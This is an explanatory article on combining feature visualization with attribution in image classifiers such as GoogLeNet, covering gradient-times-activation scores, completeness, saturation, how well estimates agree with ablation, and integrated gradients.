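# Combining feature visualization with channel and spatial attribution

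## Hidden activations, feature visualization and attribution

Feature visualization and attribution are techniques for studying the inside of a neural network. Feature visualization makes a picture of what a unit in the network responds to. Attribution divides the credit for an output among the units, or the input pixels, that produced it. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues, 2018) combines the two in interactive diagrams of an image classifier. Given a photograph of a dog, a user can see that a detector for floppy ears contributed to the answer "Labrador retriever" and look at a picture of what that detector responds to.

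### A layer as a block of numbers

A neural network computes its output in layers. Each layer combines the numbers from the previous layer using weights fixed by training, and passes the results to the next. In an image classifier, the input numbers are the red, green and blue values of each pixel, and the output numbers are logits, one score per class, which a final step turns into probabilities. The layers in between are called hidden layers. The output of a hidden unit for a given image is its activation, which, unlike a pixel value or a logit, has no predefined meaning.

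Most of the work on combined interfaces concerns convolutional networks, which apply the same detectors, such as one for curved edges, with the same weights at every position of the image. The output of one layer is therefore a three-dimensional block. Its height and width axes correspond to positions in the image, and its third axis runs over the detectors, called channels. If $A$ is the block, then $A[x,y,c]$ is the activation of channel $c$ at position $(x,y)$.

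Researchers usually apply these methods to GoogLeNet, also known as InceptionV1, which won the classification task of a large image-recognition contest in 2014. *Going Deeper with Convolutions* (Szegedy, Liu and colleagues, 2014) describes its architecture. The network takes a 224 by 224 pixel image and scores it against 1,000 classes from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Nine modules make up most of its depth. Interpretability researchers call them mixed3a to mixed5b, and the sixth, mixed4d, is the running example here.

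The output of mixed4d is a block of 14 × 14 × 528 numbers. The 528 channels come from four parallel branches: 112 from filters one cell wide, 288 from filters three cells wide, 64 from filters five cells wide, and 64 from a branch that first takes the maximum over a small neighbourhood. Every branch ends in a rectifier (ReLU), which replaces negative values with zero, so no activation in mixed4d is negative.

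There are three natural ways to cut this block:

- A **neuron** is a single entry, $A[x,y,c]$: one detector at one place. The layer has 14 × 14 × 528 = 103,488 of them.
- A **spatial position** is the column $A[x,y,:]$, which holds the activations of all 528 channels at one cell of the grid. There are 196 positions. Neighbouring cells lie 16 pixels apart in the input, but each depends on a wider patch than that, and the patches overlap.
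- A **channel** is the sheet $A[:,:,c]$, a 14 × 14 map of how strongly one detector responded across the image.

Mixed4d is a popular layer to look at because it lies between GoogLeNet's first and last modules. According to *Feature Visualization — Appendix*, an online catalogue of the network's channels, the first module contains mostly local textures, while pictures of channels in the last are mostly nonsensical collages. Mixed4d has channels for dog snouts, primates, snake heads and restaurant dishes, along with some that react to several unrelated things. Olah and colleagues chose GoogLeNet because its neurons "seem unusually semantically meaningful", though they did not know why. An interface that is easy to understand on this network may therefore be harder to understand on another.

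### Making a picture of a unit

The simplest way to find out what a channel responds to is to run many photographs through the network, record the channel's activation on each, and keep those with the highest values, called dataset examples. They are real images, so they are easy to understand, and a researcher can also look further down the ranking to see what activates the channel only weakly. Their weakness is that different objects often appear together in photographs. *Learned Features*, a textbook chapter on the subject, gives the example of a channel whose top images all show a dog with a tennis ball. The images alone don't show whether the channel responds to the dog, the ball or the combination.

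The other way is to make an image from scratch. For a single neuron, the task is to find

$$\text{img}^* = \arg\max_{\text{img}} \; A[x,y,c](\text{img}),$$

and for a whole channel the quantity to maximize is the sum over positions, $\sum_{x,y} A[x,y,c](\text{img})$. The procedure starts from random noise. A program computes how fast the chosen activation would rise with a small change in each pixel, moves all the pixels slightly in the direction that raises it, and repeats. The weights stay as they are and only the image changes. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, ran 2,560 such steps for a typical picture. The same recipe works for a class, where they got better images by maximizing the logit than by maximizing the probability. A class's probability can also rise because the scores of rival classes fall, which may be part of the reason.

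Without further constraints the recipe fails. The image fills with fine, high-frequency patterns that activate the neuron strongly and resemble nothing in the world. Part of the cause seems to lie in layers that skip over positions as they shrink the grid, since these leave checkerboard patterns in the gradient, but Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert did not claim a full explanation. They sorted the remedies by how strongly each one constrains the image:

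- A penalty on differences between neighbouring pixels suppresses the noise, and some genuine edges with it.
- Random shifts, rotations and changes of scale before each step favour patterns that still activate the unit after a small movement.
- A separate model of what natural images look like gives the most photographic results, but then it is hard to know which details came from the classifier and which from the model.

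Dataset examples are at the far end of this scale because a dataset search returns only real images. The three researchers made their own images using random transformations (shifts of up to 16 pixels and rotations of up to five degrees) and an image encoding in which fine patterns form more slowly.

Optimization helps separate what causes a channel to activate from what merely correlates with its activation. If a tennis ball has no effect on the channel, nothing pushes the optimized image to include one. However, optimization tends to produce one extreme example and miss the range of things a unit responds to. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert describe a unit in mixed4a whose optimized image looked like the top of a dog's head, including the eyes. They then optimized several images at once, with an added term that favoured differences among them, and some of the results had no eyes. The unit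 seemed to respond mainly to fur texture. The two methods together support this reading better than either would alone, since dataset examples broadly agreed with the optimized images and included a spoon with roughly the colour and texture of dog fur.

Feature visualization can show what activates a combination of channels as well as a single channel. Any weighted mixture of channels is a direction in the space of possible activations, and an image can be optimized to maximize it. For instance, adding a "black and white" neuron to a "mosaic" neuron gave a black and white mosaic. An image can also be optimized for the negative of a direction. In mixed4d, unit 484 responds most to wheels, while an image that minimizes its activation before the rectifier cuts off negative values contains something that appears to have eyes. *Learned Features* reproduces both images.

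Researchers still use both dataset search and optimization, and still criticize both. In *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) write that searching a finite dataset may find only weak or unstable examples, while optimization can produce images that activate the unit strongly but don't resemble natural images. They also criticize searches that accept every image above some activation threshold. For a rarely active unit, most of the accepted images will be only just above the threshold, so a small change in the threshold can replace many of the examples and seem to change what the unit means.

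### The semantic dictionary

Once every channel has a picture, the pictures can replace channel numbers in what Olah and colleagues call a semantic dictionary. It pairs each activation at a given position in a layer with the feature visualization of its channel, and sorts the pairs by the size of the activation. For example, the raw output of the mixed4d cell over a Labrador's ear is a list of 528 unlabelled numbers. The dictionary turns this list into a short row of images, strongest activation first, such as a floppy ear, a dog's snout or a patch of fur. Olah and Satyanarayan (2018), in a blog post that shares the article's title, contrast reporting that "neuron 538 fired a little bit", which means little even to an expert, with reporting that the floppy ear detector fired.

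The pictures depend only on the trained network, so a program can draw them once and reuse them for every photograph, changing only their order and strengths. Olah and colleagues used optimized pictures to avoid the accidental correlations in dataset examples, though the scheme works with either.

"The Building Blocks of Interpretability" labels channels with pictures rather than words because words lose information, even where a good word exists. GoogLeNet has several floppy ear detectors, which seem to differ in the droopiness and length of the ear and in what surrounds it, and the label "floppy ear" would merge them. Other patterns have no handy word, such as the column of shimmering light where the sun strikes rippling water. The phrase "floppy ear detector" is therefore shorthand for a picture. That picture is evidence about the channel rather than a definition of it, and it may not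 describe what the channel does across all its inputs.

### What each technique leaves out

The picture of a floppy ear detector is the same whatever photograph the network is classifying, so it doesn't show whether the detector was active on a particular photograph. The semantic dictionary adds this information by including the activation. But a strong activation may still have had no effect on the answer, because three more modules and a final layer lie between mixed4d and the logits, and their weights determine how the activation affects each class. The same activation can raise the logits for "Labrador retriever" and "beagle", lower the logit for some other class and leave hundreds more almost unchanged. The dictionary doesn't show which classes the activation affected or how, so a viewer who sees a floppy ear at the top of the row and concludes that it explains the answer is guessing.

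Attribution addresses this by estimating how much each unit contributed to a target, here the Labrador logit, for example by multiplying the unit's activation by the rate at which the target changes with it. However, the resulting scores don't show what each unit detects. If channel 237 of mixed4d received the highest score, the number 237 would only give the channel's position within that layer. The same number refers to a different detector in another layer. OpenAI's *Microscope*, a public collection of visualizations of the neurons in several vision models, came with a sample hypothesis in which channel 237 of mixed4b detects windows and helps to build a car detector in mixed4c. Without a picture or other description of the mixed4d channel, the person reading its score cannot tell whether the classifier relied on the dog's ear or on the grass behind it, which would lead to very different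 opinions of the classifier.

Attribution to pixels has a milder form of the same problem. It is usually shown as a saliency map, a heatmap over the photograph that marks the pixels that most affected the answer. A bright patch on a dog's head shows that the area mattered, but not whether the ear, the fur or the snout made the difference.

Feature visualization and attribution complement each other, and both can describe the same units. A channel can have a picture, an activation and a contribution to a chosen logit. An explanation that combines them is wrong if either the picture is misleading or the attribution score is incorrect. Olah and colleagues wrote that no attribution method was clearly the right one. They used a simple approximation and designed the interfaces so that a better method could replace it.

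### How the two lines of work met

Optimizing an image to activate a unit is an idea from 2009, which Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert credit to Erhan and colleagues. It reached a wide public in June 2015 through *Inceptionism*, a Google blog post by Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka (2015). They started from noise and adjusted the image until a classifier scored it as, for example, a banana. This worked only once they required neighbouring pixels to be correlated, as they are in photographs. Their images of dumbbells included a muscular arm, and they suggested that perhaps no training image had shown a dumbbell without one. This revealed something about the class as a whole, but the post did not address the attribution question of how much an arm contributed to the score of a particular photograph. Most people remember the post for a variant that amplifies whatever a layer already detects in an existing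 image. Google released the code as DeepDream, and artists began using it.

In the same year, Alexander Mordvintsev built the first prototypes of the later interfaces. The prototypes combined feature visualizations and activations with dimensionality reduction, a family of methods for compressing many numbers into a few. They did not yet include attribution, which had developed as a separate line of research that mainly produced saliency maps. Terminology was so unsettled that some papers on attribution called it "feature visualization".

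Chris Olah generalized Mordvintsev's prototypes in early 2017 and added attribution. *Feature Visualization* came out that November, while this work was under way. It names feature visualization and attribution as the two main threads of research on interpreting neural networks, covers only the first, and concludes that visualization alone will never give a fully satisfactory understanding. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* combined the two in March 2018. In their blog post on the new article, Olah and Satyanarayan said the previous year's work had not explained how the neurons connect to what the network does in practice.

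Later researchers also studied GoogLeNet but changed the units they visualized. *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* (2019) used a million photographs instead of one, averaged similar activation vectors, and drew a picture for each average, labelled with the class it most supported. Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, replaced channels with the features of a sparse autoencoder, a small additional network that rewrites a layer's activations as a sum of learned directions, only a few of them active at a time. Gorton showed an optimized picture of each feature beside dataset examples at several levels of activation. *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (2025) applied sparse autoencoders to the layer mixed4d and found that colour features draw largely on the branch with the narrowest filters.

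Later work has also applied the pairing to models other than GoogLeNet. *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto, 2025) uses attribution to select the six units that contributed most to a classification, optimizes one image to activate all six, and matches that image to short phrases. For a photograph of a cat, this method returned "whisker spots", while an earlier method that worked from the whole image had returned "cushions". Zhou and colleagues have since made feature visualizations with a diffusion model, the kind of system behind many image generators. They steer it with the activation of the feature they want to picture, so that the results stay close to natural photographs.

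## Gradient times activation as an estimate of contribution

The interfaces in *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* score each neuron by gradient times activation. For the neuron at position $(x,y)$ in channel $c$, and the logit $z_k$ of class $k$, the score is

$$C_k[x,y,c] = A[x,y,c]\;\frac{\partial z_k}{\partial A[x,y,c]}.$$

The second factor is a partial derivative, which measures how fast the logit changes when this activation changes slightly and every other activation in the layer stays the same. The derivatives for all the neurons in a layer make up the gradient. A neuron with an activation of 3 and a derivative of 0.2 for the Labrador logit gets a score of 0.6. The score is in the same units as the logit, and a negative score means the neuron counted against the class.

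One forward pass gives all the activations and one backward pass gives the whole gradient, so two passes are enough to score all 103,488 neurons of mixed4d for one class.

### The score as an estimate of removal

A more direct way to measure a neuron's contribution is ablation: set its activation to zero, rerun the later layers and record the change in the logit. Gradient times activation is an estimate of that change. Let $a$ be the neuron's actual activation, and let $z_k(t)$ be the logit when the neuron's activation is $t$ and the rest of the layer stays fixed. The neuron's removal lowers the logit by

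$$z_k(a) - z_k(0) = \int_0^a z_k'(t)\,dt.$$

The slope $z_k'(t)$ can vary between 0 and $a$. The estimate ignores this and uses the slope at the actual activation throughout, which turns the integral into $a\,z_k'(a)$. If the logit is a smooth function of the activation, Taylor's theorem gives the size of the error:

$$z_k(a) - z_k(0) = a\,z_k'(a) - \tfrac{1}{2}a^2 z_k''(\xi)$$

for some $\xi$ between 0 and $a$. Between mixed4d and the logits, however, GoogLeNet computes only weighted sums, rectifiers, averages and maxima, so $z_k(t)$ is a chain of straight segments. The estimate is exact if the slope doesn't change between 0 and $a$. Otherwise the error depends on how much the slope changes and where.

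The same derivation appears in research on pruning, which makes networks smaller by deleting the channels that matter least. In *Pruning Convolutional Neural Networks for Resource Efficient Inference*, Molchanov, Tyree and colleagues (2016) called ablation the "oracle" and looked for a substitute that takes less computation. The oracle requires a separate evaluation of the training data for every channel, and VGG-16, a widely used image classifier, has 4,224 channels. They dropped the second-order term mainly because it takes a lot of computation, and partly because they expected rectifiers to keep it small. *Pruning for Feature-Preserving Circuits in CNNs* (2022) gives the same first-order formula for a single activation.

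Pruning methods use gradient times activation to estimate a channel's effect on the training loss. They ignore the sign because a channel that strongly affects the loss in either direction is risky to delete. An interface uses the product to explain one logit on one photograph, and keeps the sign.

### Adding up scores over positions, channels and directions

Few people could read 103,488 scores, so interfaces add them up. The sum over the channels at one position gives a spatial score, and the sum over the positions of one channel gives a channel score:

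$$C_k[x,y] = \sum_c C_k[x,y,c], \qquad C_k[c] = \sum_{x,y} C_k[x,y,c].$$

Each sum is the first-order estimate of the effect of removing the whole group at once. Neurons with opposite effects cancel in such a sum. For example, in a layer with two positions and two channels, position 1 might have activations (2, 1) and gradients (0.5, −1), while position 2 has activations (0, 3) and gradients (0.4, 0.5).

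| | Channel 1 | Channel 2 | Position score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position 1 | 2 × 0.5 = 1 | 1 × (−1) = −1 | 0 |
| Position 2 | 0 × 0.4 = 0 | 3 × 0.5 = 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Channel score | 1 | 0.5 | total 1.5 |

Position 1 would look irrelevant on a heatmap of position scores, even though two detectors were active there. One raised the logit by about 1 and the other lowered it by about 1, so the position's score is zero. The zero is a correct estimate of the effect of removing both detectors together, and it is misleading only if the viewer takes it to mean that the network found nothing of interest there. The channel scores also hide individual neuron scores. Channel 1 ranks above channel 2, although the largest neuron score in the layer, 1.5, belongs to channel 2.

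Taking absolute values before adding would give position 1 a score of 2, ahead of position 2, but the result would no longer estimate the effect of removing the position. Molchanov, Mallya and colleagues (2019) faced a similar choice in *Importance Estimation for Neural Network Pruning* when they combined the scores of many weights. They could add the scores and then square the sum, or square each score and then add. For position 1, these methods give 0 and 2. The researchers found that squaring the sum correlated very poorly with measured importance for large sets of weights, which they attributed to the average gradient of the loss tending towards zero by the end of training.

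The score also applies to directions that mix several channels. If part of the activation vector at a position is $s\,\mathbf{v}$, where $\mathbf{v}$ is a direction and $s$ is its strength, the score of that part is $s\,\mathbf{v}\cdot\mathbf{g}$, where $\mathbf{g}$ is the gradient at that position. For example, the vector (2, 1) at position 1 equals 1.5 × (1, 1) plus 0.5 × (1, −1). With the gradient (0.5, −1), the first part scores −0.75 and the second 0.75. The total is still zero, and would be for any other split, because the activation vector and the gradient are perpendicular. An interface can therefore regroup the channels into directions with more readable pictures and use the same gradient.

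### Where the score is exact

The estimate is exact when the logit is a linear function of the layer's activations. If $z_k = b_k + \sum_i w_i a_i$, the derivative with respect to $a_i$ is $w_i$, so unit $i$ has a score of $w_i a_i$. Setting the unit to zero lowers the logit by this amount, and setting several units to zero lowers it by the sum of their scores.

GoogLeNet's last stage has this form. It averages each channel of mixed5b over its $N = 49$ positions and passes the averages to a linear layer:

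$$z_k = b_k + \sum_c w_{kc}\,\frac{1}{N}\sum_{x,y} A[x,y,c].$$

The score of a neuron in mixed5b is therefore $w_{kc}\,A[x,y,c]/N$, and ablating the neuron would give the same number. Class activation maps, an older kind of heatmap, use the same calculation.

*Sparks of Explainability* (2025) proves a related result for concepts, which are groups of channels found by methods such as non-negative matrix factorization. The proof covers three tests of an importance score: how fast the class score falls as one removes concepts in order of importance, how fast it rises as one restores them, and how well the importance scores predict the effect of removing random sets of concepts. At the penultimate layer, gradient times activation achieves the best possible result on all three tests, as do integrated gradients and two methods that hide parts of the activations. In experiments across layers, importance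 estimates were more faithful in layers closer to the end of the network.

Anyone pairing scores with pictures in GoogLeNet has to choose between exact scores at mixed5b, where few of the pictures are readable, and estimated scores at mixed4d, where the pictures are clearer.

### When the scores add up to the logit

Even where individual scores are wrong, their sum can be right. Consider a ReLU network without biases, the constants that a layer adds to its weighted sums. If every activation in a layer is multiplied by the same positive number $t$, then every later weighted sum, rectifier output, maximum and average also grows by the factor $t$, and so does the logit: $z_k(tA) = t\,z_k(A)$. Differentiating both sides with respect to $t$ and setting $t = 1$ gives

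$$\sum_{x,y,c} A[x,y,c]\,\frac{\partial z_k}{\partial A[x,y,c]} = z_k(A).$$

This is Euler's theorem for homogeneous functions. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) uses the scaling property to prove the result for the network's input, and the argument also applies to a hidden layer because the layers above it form a ReLU network. The scores then satisfy completeness, meaning that they sum to the target's value minus its value at a baseline. The baseline here is the all-zero layer, where the logit is zero. *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks* (2021) shows that for such networks, multiplying gradient by activation takes little compute and gives the same answer as integrated gradients with a zero baseline.

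Completeness doesn't guarantee that each score accurately estimates the effect of ablation. Suppose the logit is the larger of two activations, $z = \max(a, b)$, with $a = 3$ and $b = 2.9$. The gradient is 1 for $a$ and 0 for $b$, so the scores are 3 and 0, and they sum to the logit. But removing $a$ lowers the logit by only 0.1, because the maximum is then $b$. Removing both lowers it by 3. GoogLeNet takes maxima over neighbouring positions, and a detector often responds at several of them, so similar errors are likely in practice.

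Biases break the scaling argument because they stay the same when the activations grow. Take $z = \text{ReLU}(2a - 3)$ with $a = 2$. The logit is 1 and the gradient is 2, so the neuron's score is 4, four times the logit. The difference of −3 is the bias. In *Measuring and improving the quality of visual explanations*, Grabska-Barwińska (2020) showed that for any layer of a ReLU network, the logit equals the sum of the layer's scores plus a term for each bias in the layers above. Each term is the bias multiplied by the derivative of the logit with respect to it.

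The bias terms can be large. ResNet-50, another common image classifier, produced a gazelle logit of 18.3 for an image of a gazelle, but the scores in many layers summed to a negative number. Grabska-Barwińska then gradually reduced the biases to zero while retraining the network, which kept more than 99% of its performance. In the retrained network, the scores in every layer summed to 20.2, the gazelle logit for the same image.

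GoogLeNet seems to depend less on its biases than most of the other modern classifiers Grabska-Barwińska tested. When she set the biases to zero without retraining, GoogLeNet's accuracy fell by less than one percentage point, while their performance collapsed. GoogLeNet's outputs shrank by a roughly constant factor, so its biases affect the size of the logits more than the order of the classes. An interface can still show what share of a logit the displayed channels account for, but only if it also reports the part due to the biases.

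Grabska-Barwińska also tested whether completeness produces better heatmaps. She altered the pixels that a heatmap ranked as least important until the network changed its answer, and compared the result with what happened when she used a heatmap made for a different image. Removing ResNet-50's biases made no difference to the best heatmaps she could extract, and she concluded that completeness has little effect on interpretability. Her test is weaker evidence about rankings of channels, because it concerns which pixels matter.

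Many current language models, unlike GoogLeNet, have gated layers, which multiply two functions of the same input. Completeness also fails for these layers. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) shows that gradient times input gives twice the correct total for such a layer, even with the non-linear factor held constant. Multiplying the input by $t$ then multiplies the output by $t^2$, so by Euler's theorem the scores sum to twice the output. Halving the gradient wherever it passes through the multiplication corrects this.

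### Contribution, sensitivity and the choice of target

The gradient alone measures sensitivity, meaning how much a small change in a unit would change the target. In the table above, channel 1 has a gradient of 0.4 at position 2 but an activation of zero. The logit would rise if that unit became active, but the unit contributed nothing on this image.

In a linear classifier of handwritten digits that Grabska-Barwińska trained, the gradient for the class "3" is the same set of weights for every input image. Multiplying the gradient by the pixel values makes the explanation specific to the image. Nearly all the inked pixels of a drawn 3 then count in favour of "3", and most of those in a drawn 6 count against "1". *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2025) separates gradient methods, which measure the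 response to small changes, from perturbation methods, which alter or remove something and measure the result. Gradient times activation uses the gradient to estimate the effect of a perturbation.

Because the baseline is zero, a detector with zero activation always gets a score of zero, even when its inactivity is informative. For example, an inactive pointed-ear detector may be good evidence for a Labrador, but neither this score nor ablation to zero can reveal that. Sarpong and Commey (2026) argue in their survey, *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, that an attribution has meaning only relative to choices such as the baseline, and that researchers should report those choices. They also warn against reading attributions as causal effects. For hidden units, at least, a researcher can check the causal reading by ablating the unit.

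The choice between logits and probabilities matters as well. The classifier's final step is the softmax function, $p_k = e^{z_k}/\sum_j e^{z_j}$, so the derivative of a probability with respect to an activation $a$ is

$$\frac{\partial p_k}{\partial a} = p_k\left(\frac{\partial z_k}{\partial a} - \sum_j p_j \frac{\partial z_j}{\partial a}\right).$$

If the target is the probability, a neuron can get a high score for "Labrador" just by lowering the logits of other breeds. Its score also shrinks as the classifier becomes more certain. With two classes, the derivative of the probability with respect to its own logit is $p(1-p)$, which is 0.25 at a probability of 0.5 and about 0.01 at 0.99. A neuron with the same effect on the logit in two photographs would therefore score about 25 times lower in the one classified at 0.99 than in the one classified at 0.5. Grabska-Barwińska recounts that researchers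 noticed this early on and switched to logits.

However, a detector's score for a single logit doesn't show whether it favors that class over another. A fur detector that raises the "Labrador retriever" and "beagle" logits equally gets a high score for both. The difference between the two logits is a better target for explaining why one class ranked above the other. A detector's score for this difference is its score for the first logit minus its score for the second.

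### Saturation

The estimate is least accurate when increasing a unit's activation from zero initially has a large effect on the target but has almost none at the current activation. For example, if $f(h) = 1 - e^{-5h}$ and $h = 1$, setting $h$ to zero lowers the output from 0.993 to 0. The derivative at $h = 1$ is $5e^{-5}$, or about 0.034, so gradient times activation gives 0.034, which is about 29 times too small.

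A classifier could behave this way when it has more evidence than it needs. Once a clear floppy ear has raised the output, making the ear clearer changes little, so the derivative and the ear detector's score are both close to zero. Saturation can also occur in a piecewise linear network. The function $1 - \text{ReLU}(1-h)$ rises to 1 and then stays there, so at $h = 2$ the score is exactly zero, even though setting $h$ to zero lowers the output by 1.

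Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*, make the same objection to gradient methods for language models, that a derivative can be zero even though a larger change would move the output. They add a measure of curvature based on second derivatives, but curvature at a single point helps only to a limited extent when saturation is strong. Including the second-order term for $f(h)$ at $h = 1$ raises the estimate from 0.034 to 0.118, still far below 0.993. Integrated gradients, from *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017), avoids the problem by adding up gradients along the path from the baseline to the actual value.

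### How well the scores agree with ablation

Recent theory relates the score's accuracy to how close the network is to linear. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (Taimeskhanov and Garreau, 2025) considers all attribution methods whose scores are complete, are zero for any input that never affects the output, and add when two models are added. It proves that for a smooth function, any such method gives the gradient times the difference between the input and the baseline, plus a remainder. If small changes in the function cause only limited changes in the scores, the remainder is at most $\tfrac{1}{2}L\,d\,M$, where $M$ is the function's greatest curvature, $d$ is the number of inputs, and $L$ measures how sensitive the scores are to changes in the function.

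For a nearly linear function, then, the choice among these methods hardly matters. But for a layer like mixed4d, where $d = 103{,}488$, the theorem's bound is very loose unless the curvature is tiny. Taimeskhanov and Garreau treat the result as a criticism of the three properties, which they consider too restrictive. They suggest that the known faults of gradient times input may carry over to every method that satisfies these properties.

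Measurements on convolutional networks are encouraging. Molchanov and colleagues (2019) compared their estimates with the measured effect of removing filters, the sets of weights that produce channels, and found a rank correlation above 93% on ResNets and DenseNets trained on ImageNet. But they estimated the squared change in the loss, averaged over many images, and averaging can hide large errors on single photographs. An interface needs the signed effect on one logit for one photograph, which is harder to estimate.

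Most of the recent tests use language models, where researchers usually replace an activation with its value on a second, slightly different prompt instead of with zero. They call the exact measurement activation patching and the gradient estimate attribution patching. If $a$ is the actual activation and $a'$ the replacement, the estimate is $(a' - a)$ times the gradient. Setting $a'$ to zero gives gradient times activation with the sign reversed.

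Agreement varies enormously from model to model:

- *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) reports a weak relationship for connections between components, with an $R^2$ of 0.27, and estimates about twice as large as the measured effects. For one connection examined in detail, the effect levelled off as the activation moved towards its replacement, so the slope at the start overstated the total. Saturation in $f(h)$ causes the opposite error.
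- Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, used 100 pairs of prompts in which a model has to work out who received an object. For the feed-forward blocks of GPT-2 Large, the correlation between estimated and measured effects was 0.006, which is no better than guessing. When they replaced the gradient with coefficients from a different set of backward rules, the correlation rose to 0.956.
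- *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) compares two models that control robots. The correlation was 0.946 for GR00T N1.7 and 0.089 for π0.5, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

The RelP result suggests that the weak point is how the gradient is propagated through the later layers, since both versions multiply by the change in activation in the same way. Zhang and Wang (2026) reached a similar conclusion in *When Attribution Patching Lies*. They split the error into a second-order term and a smaller remainder, then compared the curvature of the whole downstream network with that of the patched neuron's own activation function. The downstream curvature was 2 to 66 times larger, and the two were almost uncorrelated. The shape of a single unit's response is therefore little help in judging how far to trust its score.

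Zhang and Wang measured the error on the five components with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects. The error was between about 7% and 69% across fourteen combinations of model and task. Errors of this size can change which units appear in an explanation. For one attention head in GPT-2, a component that moves information between words, the gradient score was 4.4 times too small. The head ranked seventh by measured effect but 27th by gradient score, so an interface that displayed the top twenty by gradient score would have left it out.

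They also computed the second-order term and added it to the estimate. On the GPT-2 version of the same naming task, this cut the error from 18% to 12%, and splitting the change into five smaller steps cut it to 3%. With a single step on Pythia-410M, the correction overshot and the error grew from 22% to 47%. The second-order term would do nothing for mixed4d in GoogLeNet, because the function from that layer to the logits is piecewise linear and its second derivatives are zero almost everywhere. The error there comes from the corners between the linear pieces.

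Another option is to measure a few units exactly. An interface that displays ten channels can ablate each one separately with ten additional forward passes. This would reveal any displayed channel whose score is too high, but not channels left out because their scores were too low. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, address this by measuring a sample of units with large, medium and small scores. They add the median error in the sample to the estimate of every unmeasured unit, and use the remaining measurements to check the units with the largest scores. On the language model Gemma-2-9B, this reduced the average error by 17% to 26% compared with using the same computing time to measure only the units with the largest scores.

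The correction works when most of the errors on a prompt have the same sign, as they did in these language models. Errors can also be concentrated in a few units. In GPT-2, four components accounted for 80% of the total error. Zhang and colleagues found that a component's error tends to recur across prompts of the same task. After measuring some prompts exactly, they could correct the estimate of a component's average effect on new prompts without measuring those. This reduced the error of the averages by 75% to 79% on a task of completing factual statements. If channels in an image classifier behave similarly, a designer could measure each channel's typical error once on a set of photographs and reuse the correction.

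## Path-based attribution and its dependence on the path

Gradient times activation uses the slope of the target at one point, the layer's actual activations. Path attribution starts from a baseline, moves the activations gradually to their actual values, and adds up the slopes along the way. The scores always sum to the change in the target, but individual scores can depend on the path.

### The path integral

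Let the vector $\mathbf{a}$ hold all the activations of a layer for one photograph, let $\mathbf{a}'$ be the baseline, and let $F$ be the target as the later layers compute it from this layer. A path $\gamma(t)$ leads from $\mathbf{a}'$ at $t=0$ to $\mathbf{a}$ at $t=1$. During a short step $dt$, unit $i$ changes by $\gamma_i'(t)\,dt$, and this changes the target by that amount times the partial derivative. The unit's credit is the sum of these small changes:

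$$C_i^{\gamma} = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial a_i}\big(\gamma(t)\big)\,\gamma_i'(t)\,dt.$$

Completeness follows from the chain rule and the fundamental theorem for line integrals:

$$\sum_i C_i^{\gamma} = \int_0^1 \nabla F\big(\gamma(t)\big)\cdot\gamma'(t)\,dt = \int_0^1 \frac{d}{dt}F\big(\gamma(t)\big)\,dt = F(\mathbf{a}) - F(\mathbf{a}').$$

The proof requires a gradient at almost every point of the path. Rectifiers and maxima have corners where no gradient exists. The proof still works if the path only crosses these corners, but not if it runs along one. For example, $\max(a,b)$ has no gradient anywhere on the line $a=b$. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn, 2022) therefore assumes that the path touches such corners for only a negligible part of its length.

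Integrated gradients take the straight line $\gamma(t)=\mathbf{a}'+t(\mathbf{a}-\mathbf{a}')$, which gives

$$C_i = (a_i-a_i')\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial a_i}\big(\mathbf{a}'+t(\mathbf{a}-\mathbf{a}')\big)\,dt.$$

With a zero baseline, attribution along a straight line is the activation multiplied by the average gradient along that line. An interface can therefore regroup channels into directions as it can with gradient times activation, using the average gradient instead of the gradient at the end of the line.

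The average corrects the attribution in the saturation example, $f(h)=1-e^{-5h}$ at $h=1$, where gradient times activation gave 0.034. The integral of $5e^{-5h}$ from 0 to 1 is 0.993, the full change in the output. In practice, a program approximates this integral with a sum, and the result depends on the points it samples. Ten steps at $h = 0.1, 0.2, \ldots, 1$ give about 0.77, because the slope falls steeply and each step uses the lowest slope in its interval. Ten midpoints, $0.05, 0.15, \ldots, 0.95$, give about 0.98. Sampling at the end of each step would take about 250 steps to match the accuracy of the ten midpoints. An interface for a game-playing agent used the ten points from 0.1 to 1, so its scores could contain errors of this kind.

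*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* gives 20 to 300 as the usual number of gradient evaluations. If the scores don't sum to $F(\mathbf{a})-F(\mathbf{a}')$, as completeness requires, more steps are needed. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) uses this check with 500 steps on an image classifier. The check can miss errors of opposite sign in different units, because they cancel in the sum.

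### Choosing the baseline

The baseline represents the absence of the features being scored. For pixels, the usual baseline is a black image, so a black pixel always gets a score of zero, even if it belongs to a blackbird that the network recognized by its colour. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* gives a medical example of the same problem. If a patient's blood sugar is zero and the baseline is also zero, blood sugar gets a score of zero for a prediction of high risk, even though a level of zero would be fatal.

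Zero is easier to justify as a baseline in a hidden layer that ends in a rectifier, where it means the detector is inactive. Lundstrom and colleagues set neurons to zero in their pruning experiments for this reason. But an all-zero layer is an unusual state, and the biases in later layers may produce a sizeable logit from it. If that logit is 2 and the photograph's logit is 15, the attribution scores add up to 13.

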